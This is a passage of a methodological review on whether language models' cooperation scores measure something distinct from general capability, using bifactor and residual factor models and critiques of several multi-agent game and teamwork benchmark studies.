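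Adding more cooperation tests of the same quality would mostly reduce the unique share. With ten tests, g accounts for 77% of the variance, the specific factor for 18% and the unique parts for 5%. The specific share cannot exceed 19% with any number of tests, because g explains 81% of the cooperation factor.

Subtracting the part of the score that g predicts would leave 1.09 units of specific variance and 1.08 units of unique variance. Even with a perfect proxy for general capability, the cooperation tests would share only about half of the residual variance.

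### What identifies a specific factor

Estimating the three specific loadings requires the correlations that remain among the cooperation tests once g is accounted for. Three tests leave three correlations, just enough to solve for three loadings:

b_1 = √(r_12 × r_13 / r_23)

where r_12 is what remains between tests 1 and 2. Two tests leave only one number. A remaining correlation of 0.12 could come from loadings of 0.35 and 0.35, or from 0.6 and 0.2, so the analyst has to assume something, usually that the loadings are equal. With a single test, nothing separates the specific part from measurement error. *Exploring the factor structure of the Health of the Nation Outcomes Scale*, a study of a psychiatric rating scale, states the usual rule of at least three items per specific factor. Four or more are better, because three loadings can nearly always reproduce three correlations exactly,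 which leaves no check on whether one factor is enough.

The tests also need to vary. Three versions of one bargaining game share rules, prompts and a scoring program, and their specific factor could reflect any of these. But tests that differ too much may have no common factor once g is removed. For example, a bargaining payoff mostly measures cooperative skill, while a contribution to a public pot largely measures cooperative disposition.

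The other groups matter just as much, because they determine g. Suppose the battery contains only capability tests and cooperation tests, and the two ability factors correlate 0.81. In a higher-order model, this correlation is the product of their loadings on g. Both could load 0.9. If capability loaded 1 and cooperation 0.81, 34% of the cooperation factor would be specific. If capability loaded 0.81 and cooperation 1, none of it would be. All three fit the data equally well. A third group of tests solves this problem, in principle, by supplying two more correlations.

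### Vanishing factors and negative variances

With three groups, the share of the cooperation factor that g explains is

γ_C² = (r_CK × r_CR) / r_KR

where C, K and R stand for the cooperation, knowledge and reasoning factors. If all three correlations are 0.85, g explains 85% of the cooperation factor and 15% is specific. If cooperation correlates 0.9 with each of the others, and they correlate 0.8 with each other, g explains 101% and the specific variance is −1%. A variance cannot be negative, yet these correlations are perfectly possible and differ from the first set by only 0.05. Estimation programs may report the impossible value, set it to zero or fail to produce a solution.

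This happens with real data. *Cross-National Generalizability of WISC-V and CHC Broad Ability Constructs* examined a children's intelligence test in France, Spain and the United States. In all three samples, the fluid reasoning factor had a negative residual variance and a correlation above 1 with g. Several of the ability factors correlated above 0.9. The researchers dropped the higher-order model and did not try a bifactor model because they expected the same difficulty.

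A specific variance near zero is also hard to interpret. In intelligence research, g often appears to correlate perfectly with a narrower ability such as working memory, which suggests the two may be identical. Matzke, Dolan and Molenaar (2010), in *The Issue of Power in the Identification of “g” with Lower-Order Factors*, ask whether such studies have enough statistical power to tell a perfect correlation from a high one. The same question applies when a cooperation factor has almost no specific variance, especially since studies of language models tend to have few cases.

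Eid and colleagues point out that when a specific factor vanishes from a bifactor model, its tests load only on g, and g comes to mean whatever those tests measure. If the reasoning factor vanished, "general capability" would effectively mean reasoning. Researchers rarely mention this change in meaning.

### Predicting an outcome from g and the specific factor

Researchers who fit a bifactor model will probably want to know whether the cooperation-specific factor predicts something outside the battery, such as success in team projects. Eid and colleagues showed that this analysis can fail completely, even though the model looks ideal for it because its factors are uncorrelated and their contributions should simply add.

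They analysed the scores of 219 people, with an average age of 16, on tests of verbal analogies, number series and mental paper folding, along with their school grades. Each test supplied two scores, one from the odd-numbered questions and one from the even-numbered ones. If every loading equals 1, then

covariance(test, grade) = covariance(g, grade) + covariance(S_k, grade)

The three kinds of test give three such equations, but the equations have four unknowns, which are the grade's covariances with g and with each specific factor. Raising the covariance with g by 0.1 and lowering the other three by 0.1 each would not change anything researchers can observe.

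Eid and colleagues could therefore get opposite answers from the same data. g correlated 0.57 with mathematics grades when they assumed that the specific factors were unrelated to grades, and the specific factors correlated 0.45 to 0.57 with mathematics grades when they assumed that g was unrelated to grades. Both versions fitted very well. Letting the loadings on g differ made the equations solvable in theory, but the loadings were so similar that the standard errors became very large. Neither g nor any specific factor was then a significant predictor, although the tests clearly predicted grades.

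Similar loadings are common because test designers often aim for them. Researchers could publish whichever version fits their view, either the one in which a separate cooperative ability predicts project success or the one in which only g does.

### Why a good fit proves little

Researchers usually choose between factor models by their fit, meaning how closely the correlations that a model implies match the observed ones. Because a bifactor model is more flexible, it can fit data that a different process produced. Murray and Johnson (2013), in *The limitations of model fit in comparing the bi-factor versus higher-order models*, simulated test scores for 500 people from a higher-order model. When the data followed that model exactly, the bifactor and higher-order models did equally well on three common fit indices. When they added a few small links between tests that neither model included,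 the bifactor model fitted better. They concluded that its better fit was "not necessarily because it is a better description of ability structure".

That comparison used only one dataset per condition. *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models* (2015) drew 1,000 samples per condition and added no such links. In one condition, a higher-order model generated the data and each sample had 200 cases. By the comparative fit index, which penalises extra parameters, one model fit best without a tie in 401 samples. The best model was the bifactor model in 46% of these, the true model in 18%, and a model with correlated ability factors and no g in most of the rest.

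These figures may exaggerate the bias. In the same condition, the higher-order model's average error on another index, RMSEA, stayed at about 0.03 when the sample grew from 200 to 800. It should have shrunk, as it did for the other two models when they had generated the data, so the fitted higher-order model may not have exactly matched the model used to generate its data. In the simulations, bifactor models were also harder to estimate. All 405 analyses that failed to reach a solution were bifactor analyses, and 374 of them had only 200 cases.

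In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues tested flexibility more directly by fitting models to 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 tests. Three of the bifactor models had 48 parameters each and differed only in how they grouped the tests. The one with three specific factors met a chosen standard of fit for 41.7% of the matrices, the one with four for 35.0% and the one with five for 29.6%. Larger groups let the specific factors explain the correlations between more pairs of tests, 35 of the 120 pairs in the three-factor model and 18 in the five-factor model. A bifactor model with a few broad groups, such as knowledge, reasoning and cooperation, may therefore fit well partly because of how the tests are grouped.

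Bader and Moshagen (2022) concluded that the number of parameters explains nearly all of the bifactor model's advantage, so fit indices that penalise parameters allow a fair comparison. Bonifay and colleagues reply that those simulations did not hold the number of parameters constant. Their percentages should not be applied directly to benchmark scores, because their random matrices include many negative correlations and benchmarks usually correlate positively.

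Research on mental illness shows the risk of relying on model fit. Hundreds of studies have reported a general factor of mental illness, mostly because a bifactor model fit the data well, even though the loadings varied markedly from study to study. *Three Concerns With Applying a Bifactor Model as a Structure of Psychopathology* (2016) is one published objection.

Ignoring how cases are grouped can also produce a convincing bifactor model. Strauss and Preacher, in *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, analysed mathematics and science scores for 8,074 American eighth-graders in 211 schools. A bifactor model fitted almost perfectly, with an omega hierarchical of 0.93. But a model with separate, correlated mathematics and science factors among students and a single factor for differences between schools also fitted the data. In simulations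 of this kind of structure, the bifactor model typically overstated the general loadings. The same could happen in a study of language models if some developers' models do better on everything, because the differences between developers would look like a strong g.

One way to check for excess flexibility is to refit the model after scrambling the groups. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) does this with more than 4,000 language models' results on benchmark questions, assigning questions to benchmarks at random but keeping the number per benchmark the same. If a bifactor model fits the scrambled version as well as the real one, its specific factors do not depend on what the benchmarks measure.

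### Using capability tests as the reference

The ordinary bifactor model treats all groups of tests alike. Eid (2020), in *Multi-Faceted Constructs in Abnormal Psychology*, argues that this makes sense only if the groups are interchangeable, and that they usually are not. Exams and negotiation games are clearly not interchangeable samples from one set of abilities. Eid's alternative is the bifactor(S−1) model, which has one specific factor fewer than the number of groups. The group without a specific factor becomes the reference, and it alone defines the general factor. With capability tests as the reference, the equations are

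capability score_j = λ_j G + ε_j

cooperation score_j = λ_j (βG + S) + ε_j

G is now whatever the capability tests share, and the expression in brackets is the cooperation factor, F. Rearranging it gives

S = F − βG

This has the same form as a residual score, without the intercept because the factors have means of zero. But F and G are latent factors, so if the model is right, S contains neither the luck in individual cooperation games nor the errors in one exam.

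A model's value on S therefore has to be read like a residual. In Eid's example, a child's hyperactivity is 3 points above average, and their score on S, the specific factor for inattention, is −1. Eid's equation for inattention, 0.6 × hyperactivity + S, gives 0.8, so the child is more inattentive than average but less inattentive than other equally hyperactive children. Eid recommends reporting both the specific factor score and the ordinary factor score, which compares a child with everyone.

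This model also avoids the estimation problems above. With suitable constraints, it is a rearrangement of the model in which the ability factors correlate, so it fits exactly as well. It needs no third group to identify g because it does not estimate a g beyond the capability tests.

The price is a different meaning of "specific". Suppose the reasoning tests are the reference and the reasoning factor, like the cooperation factor, loads 0.9 on g. The two factors then correlate 0.81, so β is 0.81 and S has a variance of 1 − 0.81² = 0.34. In the bifactor model, the specific part of the cooperation factor had a variance of only 0.19. The same three cooperation tests now divide up differently:

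| Part of the summed cooperation score | Bifactor model | Reasoning as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| General or reference factor | 68% | 55% |
| Cooperation-specific factor | 16% | 29% |
| Unique to single tests | 16% | 16% |

Cooperation looks nearly twice as distinct in the last column, although the scores are the same. The extra 13 points come from the gap between reasoning and g, so S includes some general capability. In this example, S correlates 0.29 with g.

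Changing the reference can also change the conclusions. When Eid and colleagues used verbal analogies as the reference, number series and paper folding added nothing to the prediction of English grades. When they used number series instead, verbal analogies did improve the prediction. The overall fit was the same both times.

The specific factors in Eid's version may correlate with one another, unlike those in an ordinary bifactor model. A researcher could therefore put bargaining and coordination tests in separate groups and test whether the two abilities still correlate after the model accounts for capability. Such a correlation could reflect a broader cooperative skill, but a narrow reference can also produce one by itself, as a noisy proxy can with residuals. If bargaining, coordination and the reasoning reference each load 0.9 on g and share nothing else, the specific factors for bargaining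 and coordination correlate 0.45. If the reference loaded 0.99 on g, the correlation would be only 0.08. The reference tests should therefore cover many kinds of capability, so that what they share is as close to g as possible.

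## Comparisons of cooperation and capability scores across models

Few studies have run enough cooperation and capability benchmarks on the same models to fit a factor model. Most give a group of models one social or cooperative test and compare the results with their capability scores. The conclusions these comparisons can support depend on which models are included and whether the test measures cooperative skill or cooperative disposition.

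### Emotional understanding and the safetywashing test

In *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023), models read short dialogues full of conflict or tension, written by GPT-4, and rate from 0 to 10 how strongly one character would feel each of four emotions. The scoring rescales the four ratings to add up to 10, sums their absolute differences from Paech's own reference ratings, and subtracts the total from 10. For example, ratings of 6, 0, 7 and 7 become 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. These differ from reference ratings of 1, 0, 4 and 5 by a total of 4, so the score is 6. Random answers score about 0.

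Models' scores on 60 such questions correlated 0.97 with their scores on MMLU and 0.91 with HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Paech had expected this, and suggested that the benchmark may capture broad intelligence. A correlation of 0.97 leaves only about 6% of the variance for measurement error and any separate emotional ability combined. However, the models ranged from OpenAI's old Ada, which scored 2, to GPT-4, which scored 63, and almost any test that requires careful reading would rank them in much the same order.

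*Safetywashing* (2024) turned this kind of comparison into a general check on safety benchmarks. The method runs many models on capability tests, such as LogiQA for logic and PIQA for physical common sense, and uses the first principal component of the results as each model's capability score. It then computes the Spearman rank correlation between the capability and safety scores. A high correlation suggests that the safety benchmark mostly measures capability, and a negative one means that safety scores get worse as capability increases. A low correlation counts as a sign that the benchmark measures something distinct, although noise alone can also produce one.

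### Unequal gains in 41 Qwen and LLaMA models

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* that making models better at working alone does not make them comparably better at working with others. They tested 31 Qwen and 10 LLaMA models released from 2023 to 2025, with 0.5 to 235 billion parameters.

Four benchmarks measured single-agent ability: MATH-500 (mathematics), HumanEval (programming), MMLU-Pro and GPQA (graduate-level science). Two others measured social understanding: ToMBench, with 2,860 questions about what other people believe, want or intend, and EmoBench, with 400 about emotions. CoordinationQA, the question-answering part of Agashe and colleagues' LLM-Coordination benchmark, measured multi-agent planning with 198 questions drawn from four coordination games.

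From the first Qwen generation to the third, the single-agent accuracy of models with about 8 billion parameters rose from 0.23 to 0.64, while their social understanding rose only from 0.44 to 0.55. Planning accuracy at this size stayed between about 0.2 and 0.35 in both families. Among models with just under 2 billion parameters, single-agent accuracy tripled while planning accuracy rose by about 30%. Hu and colleagues conclude that multi-agent ability will not emerge as a by-product of single-agent ability.

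Unequal gains do not show this, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and in the score that guessing would earn. The four single-agent benchmarks also gained very unequally:

| Benchmark | Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| HumanEval | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| GPQA | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| CoordinationQA (average of three parts) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

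Scores on GPQA improved almost as little as scores on CoordinationQA. If a small improvement implies that coordination is a separate ability, then graduate-level science would also be separate from mathematics and programming, yet Hu and colleagues count all three as single-agent ability.

The flat trend in planning also holds mainly for the smaller models. Hu and colleagues report little or no upward trend at around 72 billion parameters, but in their appendix the average CoordinationQA scores of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen models rise over four generations, from 0.39 to 0.47, 0.51 and 0.52. The scores of LLaMA models of similar size are less regular, at 0.33, 0.50, 0.41 and 0.50.

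Correlation is a fairer summary because it does not depend on the scales. Across all 41 models in the appendix, average single-agent accuracy correlates 0.83 with average CoordinationQA accuracy and 0.88 with average social understanding. Models with higher single-agent accuracy usually did better on the multi-agent questions too, but by fewer points.

Social understanding and planning correlate 0.87, and their partial correlation given single-agent accuracy is about 0.50. The partial correlation need not reflect a shared social ability, because a single general factor would produce the same pairwise correlations among the three scores if it accounted for 85% of the variance in the single-agent average. The other 15% would be error and skills specific to the average's four benchmarks, which is quite plausible for a score that is half mathematics and programming.

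Some models with similar single-agent scores still differ widely in planning:

| Model | Single-agent average | Social understanding average | CoordinationQA average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

With 198 questions answered once each, a score of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.15 between two models is probably not due to chance in any single comparison. But 41 models form 820 pairs, and some of those pairs will have wide gaps by chance.

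Qwen2-72B and Qwen3-8B may differ because of size. The newer small models improved greatly in mathematics and programming, perhaps because developers trained them heavily on both, and that training may not help with Hanabi. The second pair does not fit this explanation, since the smaller model plans better. A regression would give Qwen3-8B a clearly negative residual, but the cause could be either poor coordination or a single-agent average that overstates its general capability.

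CoordinationQA also tests only part of cooperation. A model answers questions about a game situation without playing with a partner, and it has no incentive to withhold cooperation. The score therefore reflects cooperative skill and hardly any disposition to cooperate. Three quarters of the models are Qwen models and the rest come from one other family, so the results may also partly reflect how Alibaba trained Qwen.

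A more recent study of persuasion, *PerSo* (2026), also infers separate abilities from unequal gains. Scores rose 10.5 points on its behavioural task and about 8.4 points on its cognitive task from the 4-billion to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. It also reports that some models swap ranks between the two tasks, which is better evidence for separate abilities if the swaps are larger than the measurement error.

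### Teamwork scored only on tasks that models can solve alone

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tried to design a benchmark that removes individual ability from the score. It has 240 tasks in eight areas of teamwork, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut, getting a withdrawn colleague to share a key fact, and checking work that a weaker model left behind. A scripted teammate creates the difficulty in each task. Each model first attempts every task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solves alone count toward its teamwork score.

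Even so, the teamwork scores of 17 models correlated 0.92 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public composite of capability tests. Solving a task alone with all the facts apparently takes much less general capability than solving it in a team. Tasks on taking initiative, for example, require the model to notice a need that nobody mentions, such as a colleague's order that must go out before a price rise. The leading closed models passed 73% of these tasks and the open-weight models 16%, mostly because the weaker models never noticed the need. Only 12% of failures on these tasks came after a model had noticed it.

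Wu and colleagues nevertheless call teamwork a distinct ability, because models with nearly the same index can differ by up to 11 points in teamwork score. Gemini 4 Argon has an index of 52.6 and a teamwork score of 76.6, while Claude Fable 5.1 has 53.4 and 65.3. These differences are essentially residual scores. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each score about 11 points above the line that best predicts teamwork from the index, and GLM-5.3 scores about 10 points below it.

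Gaps this large are well outside the benchmark's margin of error of about 4 points either way. The capability proxy is less certain, because the index measures each model at its highest reasoning setting while the teamwork scores come from the default setting. If the index has a reliability of 0.95, the residuals have a reliability of about 0.6. They probably reflect a real difference between models, but not necessarily in cooperative skill. The three models furthest above the line come from Google and OpenAI, so the difference could be a habit that the two developers trained into their models.

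The correlation depends heavily on which models are included. It falls only to 0.89 without the two weakest models, but it is −0.52 among the six models with an index above 50. Six models are far too few to show that capability harms teamwork. The reversal does mean that the index is little help in comparing teamwork among the strongest models, even though it predicts teamwork well across the whole range.

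One of the eight areas, handling conflict, showed the opposite pattern from the other seven. In these tasks the model divides resources with a teammate who presses for a split that is slightly worse for the team and threatens to walk out. The model scores 1 for reaching the best joint deal, 0.5 for holding firm without reaching it, and 0 for giving in. The leading models found the best deal in every run when working alone, in 84% of runs with a calm teammate, and in 14% under pressure. Because they could find the best deal alone, their giving way under pressure looks like an accommodating disposition.

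The scores for handling conflict correlated −0.34 with the index, whereas the other seven areas correlated between 0.75 and 0.95. With only 17 models, the true correlation for conflict could plausibly be from about −0.70 to 0.17. The negative sign also depends on the scoring rule. Giving in lowered the team's total only slightly, since deals reached that way averaged 93% of the best possible total. Holding firm was more likely to end in no deal, which happened in 10% of runs for open-weight models and 1% for the leading ones. A measure that counted a failed negotiation as zero points for the team would correlate −0.55 with the conflict score, so the models that look worst at handling conflict would tend to look best.

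### Bargaining results beside standard benchmarks

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) had six models haggle with one another in 1,737 rounds. The seller had paid 40 units of an invented currency for an item, and the buyer would pay at most 60. Each side knew only its own limit, and they had ten turns to agree on a price. The seller won if the price ended above 50, and the buyer won if it ended below.

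Jeon and colleagues compared the win rates with the models' published scores on MMLU, HumanEval, MATH and GPQA, and report that models with better benchmark scores generally had better negotiation results. They did not compute a correlation, and several benchmark scores are missing.

| Model | MMLU | Wins as seller | Wins as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not listed | 68% | 66% |
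| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.9 | 60% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 88.5 | 42% | 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.4 | 8% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.9 | 5% | 42% |

For the five models with an MMLU score, the correlation with seller wins is 0.73, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98. GPT-4-Turbo is the clear exception, since it won 8% of rounds as a seller while Gemini 1.5 Pro, with almost the same MMLU score, won 60%. GPT-4-Turbo did about as well as GPT-4o when buying, so it does not seem to be a poor negotiator in general.

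Like the payoffs in the rice-trading game, the win rate mostly measures hard bargaining. Jeon and colleagues also assigned the models personalities. Sellers told to be competitive won 65% of the time, compared with 16% for cooperative sellers and 15% for altruistic ones. The instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, so win rates reflect how closely a model follows its assigned personality as well as how well it negotiates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won most often, and its results also changed most with the personality.

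### Social dilemmas in which every model has the same goal

In *CoopEval*, an ICML paper, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed much of the influence of disposition by telling every model to maximise its own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game.

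In single-round games, nearly all the models defected. The average payoff was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and scored −0.13. In its reasoning, it sometimes identified the better action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its cooperation rate therefore came at least partly from poor play.

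Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that even selfish players could benefit from cooperating. The average payoff rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 when they could hand their decision to a mediator, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts with side payments. The differences between models now looked more like differences in skill. With a mediator, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned about 0.86, GPT-5.2 earned 0.76, Qwen 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24.

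That order is roughly what one would expect from general capability, but Tewolde and colleagues did not compare the payoffs with capability scores, and six entries would be too few for a useful correlation. The order also depended on the rules. When players changed partners every round and could see a detailed record of past behaviour, Qwen had the highest average payoff (0.32) and Gemini without reasoning had the lowest (0.09).

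Payoffs reflect more than cooperative skill, even when players share a goal. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, so part of its payoff came at other players' expense. Claude averaged only 0.56 because it was sometimes too generous to models that then defected.

### Cooperation rates across developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* did not instruct its 25 models to be selfish, so its cooperation rates mostly measure disposition. All of the models are able to choose the cooperative option, and the games record whether they do. The study concludes that these dispositions cannot be inferred from capability benchmarks, but it reports averages for each developer rather than comparing cooperation rates with a capability score.

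The trends within developers still make a simple link between cooperation and capability unlikely. OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models cooperated more with each generation, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Both lines presumably became more capable, so no single curve relating cooperation to capability would fit both.

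Among Anthropic's models, the apparent link between cooperation and capability may partly reflect differences in how the models were tested. The two small Haiku models cooperated only 39% to 40% of the time, far less than the four leading models. But the 16 mostly cheaper models, including Haiku, played one another and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, while the nine leading models played only the fixed strategies, once per combination.

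As a result, Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents had defected in the previous round about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.6's had done so 28% of the time. If Haiku had faced the same mix as Opus, the gap between the two after the opening round would have shrunk from about 31 points to 17. This adjustment is rough because a tit-for-tat opponent defects only after the model does, so Opus's own moves created some of its easier conditions.

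Models with equal cooperation rates can also have different motives. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth, when nobody could retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Stopping at the end requires noticing that the game is ending, so Gemini's pattern probably involves some strategic skill, even though it lowers the cooperation score.

In the study's coordination games, which involve less conflict of interest, the models all scored between 0.62 and 0.85. This narrow range makes it hard to tell whether more capable models coordinate better, because small errors can change the models' ranking.

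### Which scores follow capability

Across a wide range of models, scores that mostly measure skill are higher for more capable models. The table's approximate 95% intervals are too narrow because they treat every model as independent.

| Score | What it mostly measures | Models | Correlation with capability | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork overall (Wu and colleagues) | Skill | 17 | 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
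| Social understanding (Hu and colleagues) | Skill | 41 | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| CoordinationQA (Hu and colleagues) | Skill | 41 | 0.83 | 0.71 to 0.91 |
| Seller wins (Jeon and colleagues) | Hard bargaining | 5 | 0.73 | −0.43 to 0.98 |
| Handling conflict (Wu and colleagues) | Disposition | 17 | −0.34 | −0.70 to 0.17 |

Scores that depend on how a model tends to act have no such regular relationship with capability, but the skill behind them may still be closely related to g. Suppose a cooperation score is the sum of a skill that correlates 0.9 with g and a disposition that is unrelated to g and has three times the skill's variance across models. The score then correlates only 0.45 with g, although g explains most of the variance in the skill.

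Skill and disposition can also have opposite effects on outcomes. In the conflict tasks of Wu and colleagues, models that did better in the other seven areas asked about the teammate's needs more often but gave in more often. How often a model reached the best deal did not correlate with its results in those areas.

Noise lowers correlations too, but it rarely explains a very low one by itself. If a cooperation score measured only g plus error, and the capability proxy were nearly perfect, a correlation of 0.16 would require a reliability of about 0.03, so almost all of the variation in the score would be random. Small samples are a more likely cause. The correlation of 0.16 between teamwork and Arena ratings in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* is based on eight models, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

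## A study of 41 open-weight models that controls for capability

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, put six cooperation scores and five capability controls into one regression to predict how well a team of copies of the same model carries out a research project. They conclude that cooperative disposition is a measurable trait "not reducible to general ability".

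The 41 open-weight models have between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters and come from 12 families by the paper's count. Fifteen are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Five models appear twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. An earlier version of the paper from April 2026 had 35 models. The results below are from the October version unless stated otherwise.

### The games

In the standard setup, ten players in two groups of five choose numbers between 0 and 10. The weakest-link game pays each player

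2 × (lowest effort among all ten players) − (own effort)

If everyone chooses 10, each player earns 10. If one player chooses 3 and the rest choose 10, that player earns 3 and the others lose 4 each. Nobody gains by exploiting the others, so the only reason to choose a lower number is the fear that someone else will.

In the common-pool game, the players share 100 tokens and each may take up to 10. The tokens left over triple and everyone gets an equal share:

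(own extraction) + 3 × (100 − total extraction) / 10

A token is worth 1 to the player who takes it and 0.3 to that player if it stays in the pool. If nobody takes anything, each player ends with 30 tokens, and if everyone takes 10, each ends with 10. A second version adds sanctions. After seeing what the others took, a player can spend one token to cut another player's payoff by two.

The O-Ring game takes its name from the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker withdraws between 0 and 10 units from a shared pool of 200 and pays 1 token per unit. A team's production is

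1,000 × (share of the pool remaining) × (each member's withdrawal / 10, all multiplied together)

If both teams produce at least 50, every worker receives 20 tokens. When all ten workers withdraw 6 units, each team produces about 54 and each worker nets 14 tokens. If they withdraw 5 units each, each team produces only 23 and every worker loses 5 tokens. If they withdraw 10 units each, both teams easily reach 50, but each worker nets only 10 tokens.

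The other two games are a public goods game and a collective-risk game, in which the players must jointly contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing all their savings.

A model's score in a game is its average choice, which is hard to interpret because a high number is cooperative in the weakest-link game, selfish in the common-pool game and wasteful in the O-Ring game once it passes 6. In the April version, small models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B chose almost the maximum in all three games for which Kumar and colleagues give figures. They took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool, chose efforts of 9.9 to 10, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round in the collective-risk game, where a fair share was about 1.25. As the paper notes, these models fail to tell the games apart. Their choices reflect limited skill more than any disposition, and their habit of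 picking high numbers probably makes scores correlate across games.

### Teams that write research reports

The research project involves four teams, which prepare data, build a model, evaluate it and write the report. Each team has two or three agents. The agents can save files for other teams, send messages and ask another team to redo its work, and all except those on the writing team can run code. The four tasks use synthetic datasets with known answers. In the ecology task, for example, a good report gives the right number of species and identifies an abrupt change in the ecosystem.

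Each team shares a budget of $0.50 to $10, which pays for every token its agents read or write. The agents receive a warning to finish concisely when 30% of the budget remains, and an instruction to wrap up immediately at 15%. The experiments also vary whether agents can see the budget and whether the prompt tells them to think about what others know and want. In total, there were 3,473 combinations of model and condition, with about five runs of each, or 17,388 runs.

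GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each report from 1 to 5 on three measures. Completeness depends on how many of seven standard sections have real content. Quality covers the methods, statistics and use of other teams' results. Accuracy measures how well the findings match the true patterns in the data. The regression uses scores between 0 and 1.

### A model with two levels

A model's average choice over 50 or so games contains some luck. The lower level of the analysis therefore treats the average as a noisy reading of a latent disposition, θ:

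observed average = θ + error

The spread of a model's results across its games determines how large the error is likely to be, and the analysis pulls noisier averages closer to the mean for that game. The upper level predicts the score of model i in condition k:

score = α + β × θ_i + γ × x_k + δ × b_i + error_ik

Here θ_i contains the model's six dispositions, and x_k describes the condition, including the task, budget and team size. The capability controls, b_i, are scores on MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and IFEval (a test of instruction following), the logarithm of model size, and whether the model is a reasoning variant. The Bayesian method starts from broad initial assumptions about the coefficients, updates them with the data, and estimates both levels together.

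This corrects for noise in the game scores but treats the benchmark scores as free of noise. Noise in the benchmarks matters more for the claim that disposition is separate from capability, because controlling for a noisy proxy removes only part of general capability's effect on the game scores.

Some of the benchmark scores look wrong. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores 30.1 on IFEval, by far the lowest of the 41 models, although it ranks ninth on GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA. That one score accounts for 38% of the variance in IFEval scores. Qwen3.5-9B scores 51.2 on MATH-500, below the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B at 55.2, but it leads that model by 82.5 to 24.7 on MMLU-Pro. Errors in how the scoring program read the answers seem a more likely cause than a real gap in mathematical ability.

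### The coefficients

Each game and benchmark coefficient below is the predicted change in the report's score when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. The reasoning coefficient compares reasoning variants with other models.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common-pool extraction | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043* |
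| Common-pool extraction with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Weakest-link effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| IFEval | +0.005 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.014 | −0.094 | −0.154 |
| MATH-500 | +0.001* | +0.020 | +0.109 |
| Log size | +0.004* | +0.045 | +0.081 |
| Reasoning variant | −0.016 | −0.001* | −0.037 |

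(An asterisk marks coefficients whose 95% interval includes zero.)

O-Ring withdrawal is the only game score with noticeably negative coefficients for both quality and completeness and a negative coefficient for accuracy. In the April version, Kumar and colleagues interpreted withdrawal as using up shared resources that other teams need. That reading only partly fits the game, because a worker who withdraws more pays for it and raises its own team's output, while a worker who withdraws nothing makes the whole system fail. With five workers per team, the best choice is 6, but a negative linear coefficient treats 0 as better than 6. The result could also mean that models that pick 10 in every game write worse reports.

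Kumar and colleagues write in their abstract that models that coordinate well in games produce reports that are better on all three outcomes. The table does not support this for the weakest-link game, their purest test of coordination, where higher effort predicts slightly better accuracy but lower quality and completeness.

### Opposite signs for nearly identical games

The two common-pool games begin with the same decision, but the coefficient of extraction for quality is +0.651 in the game without sanctions and −0.520 in the game with them. The residual spread and the share of variance explained imply that the quality scores have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a one-unit rise in extraction in the unsanctioned game would by itself raise predicted quality by about four standard deviations. Other terms have to cancel most of this rise, and the sanctioned game's negative coefficient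 is the obvious candidate.

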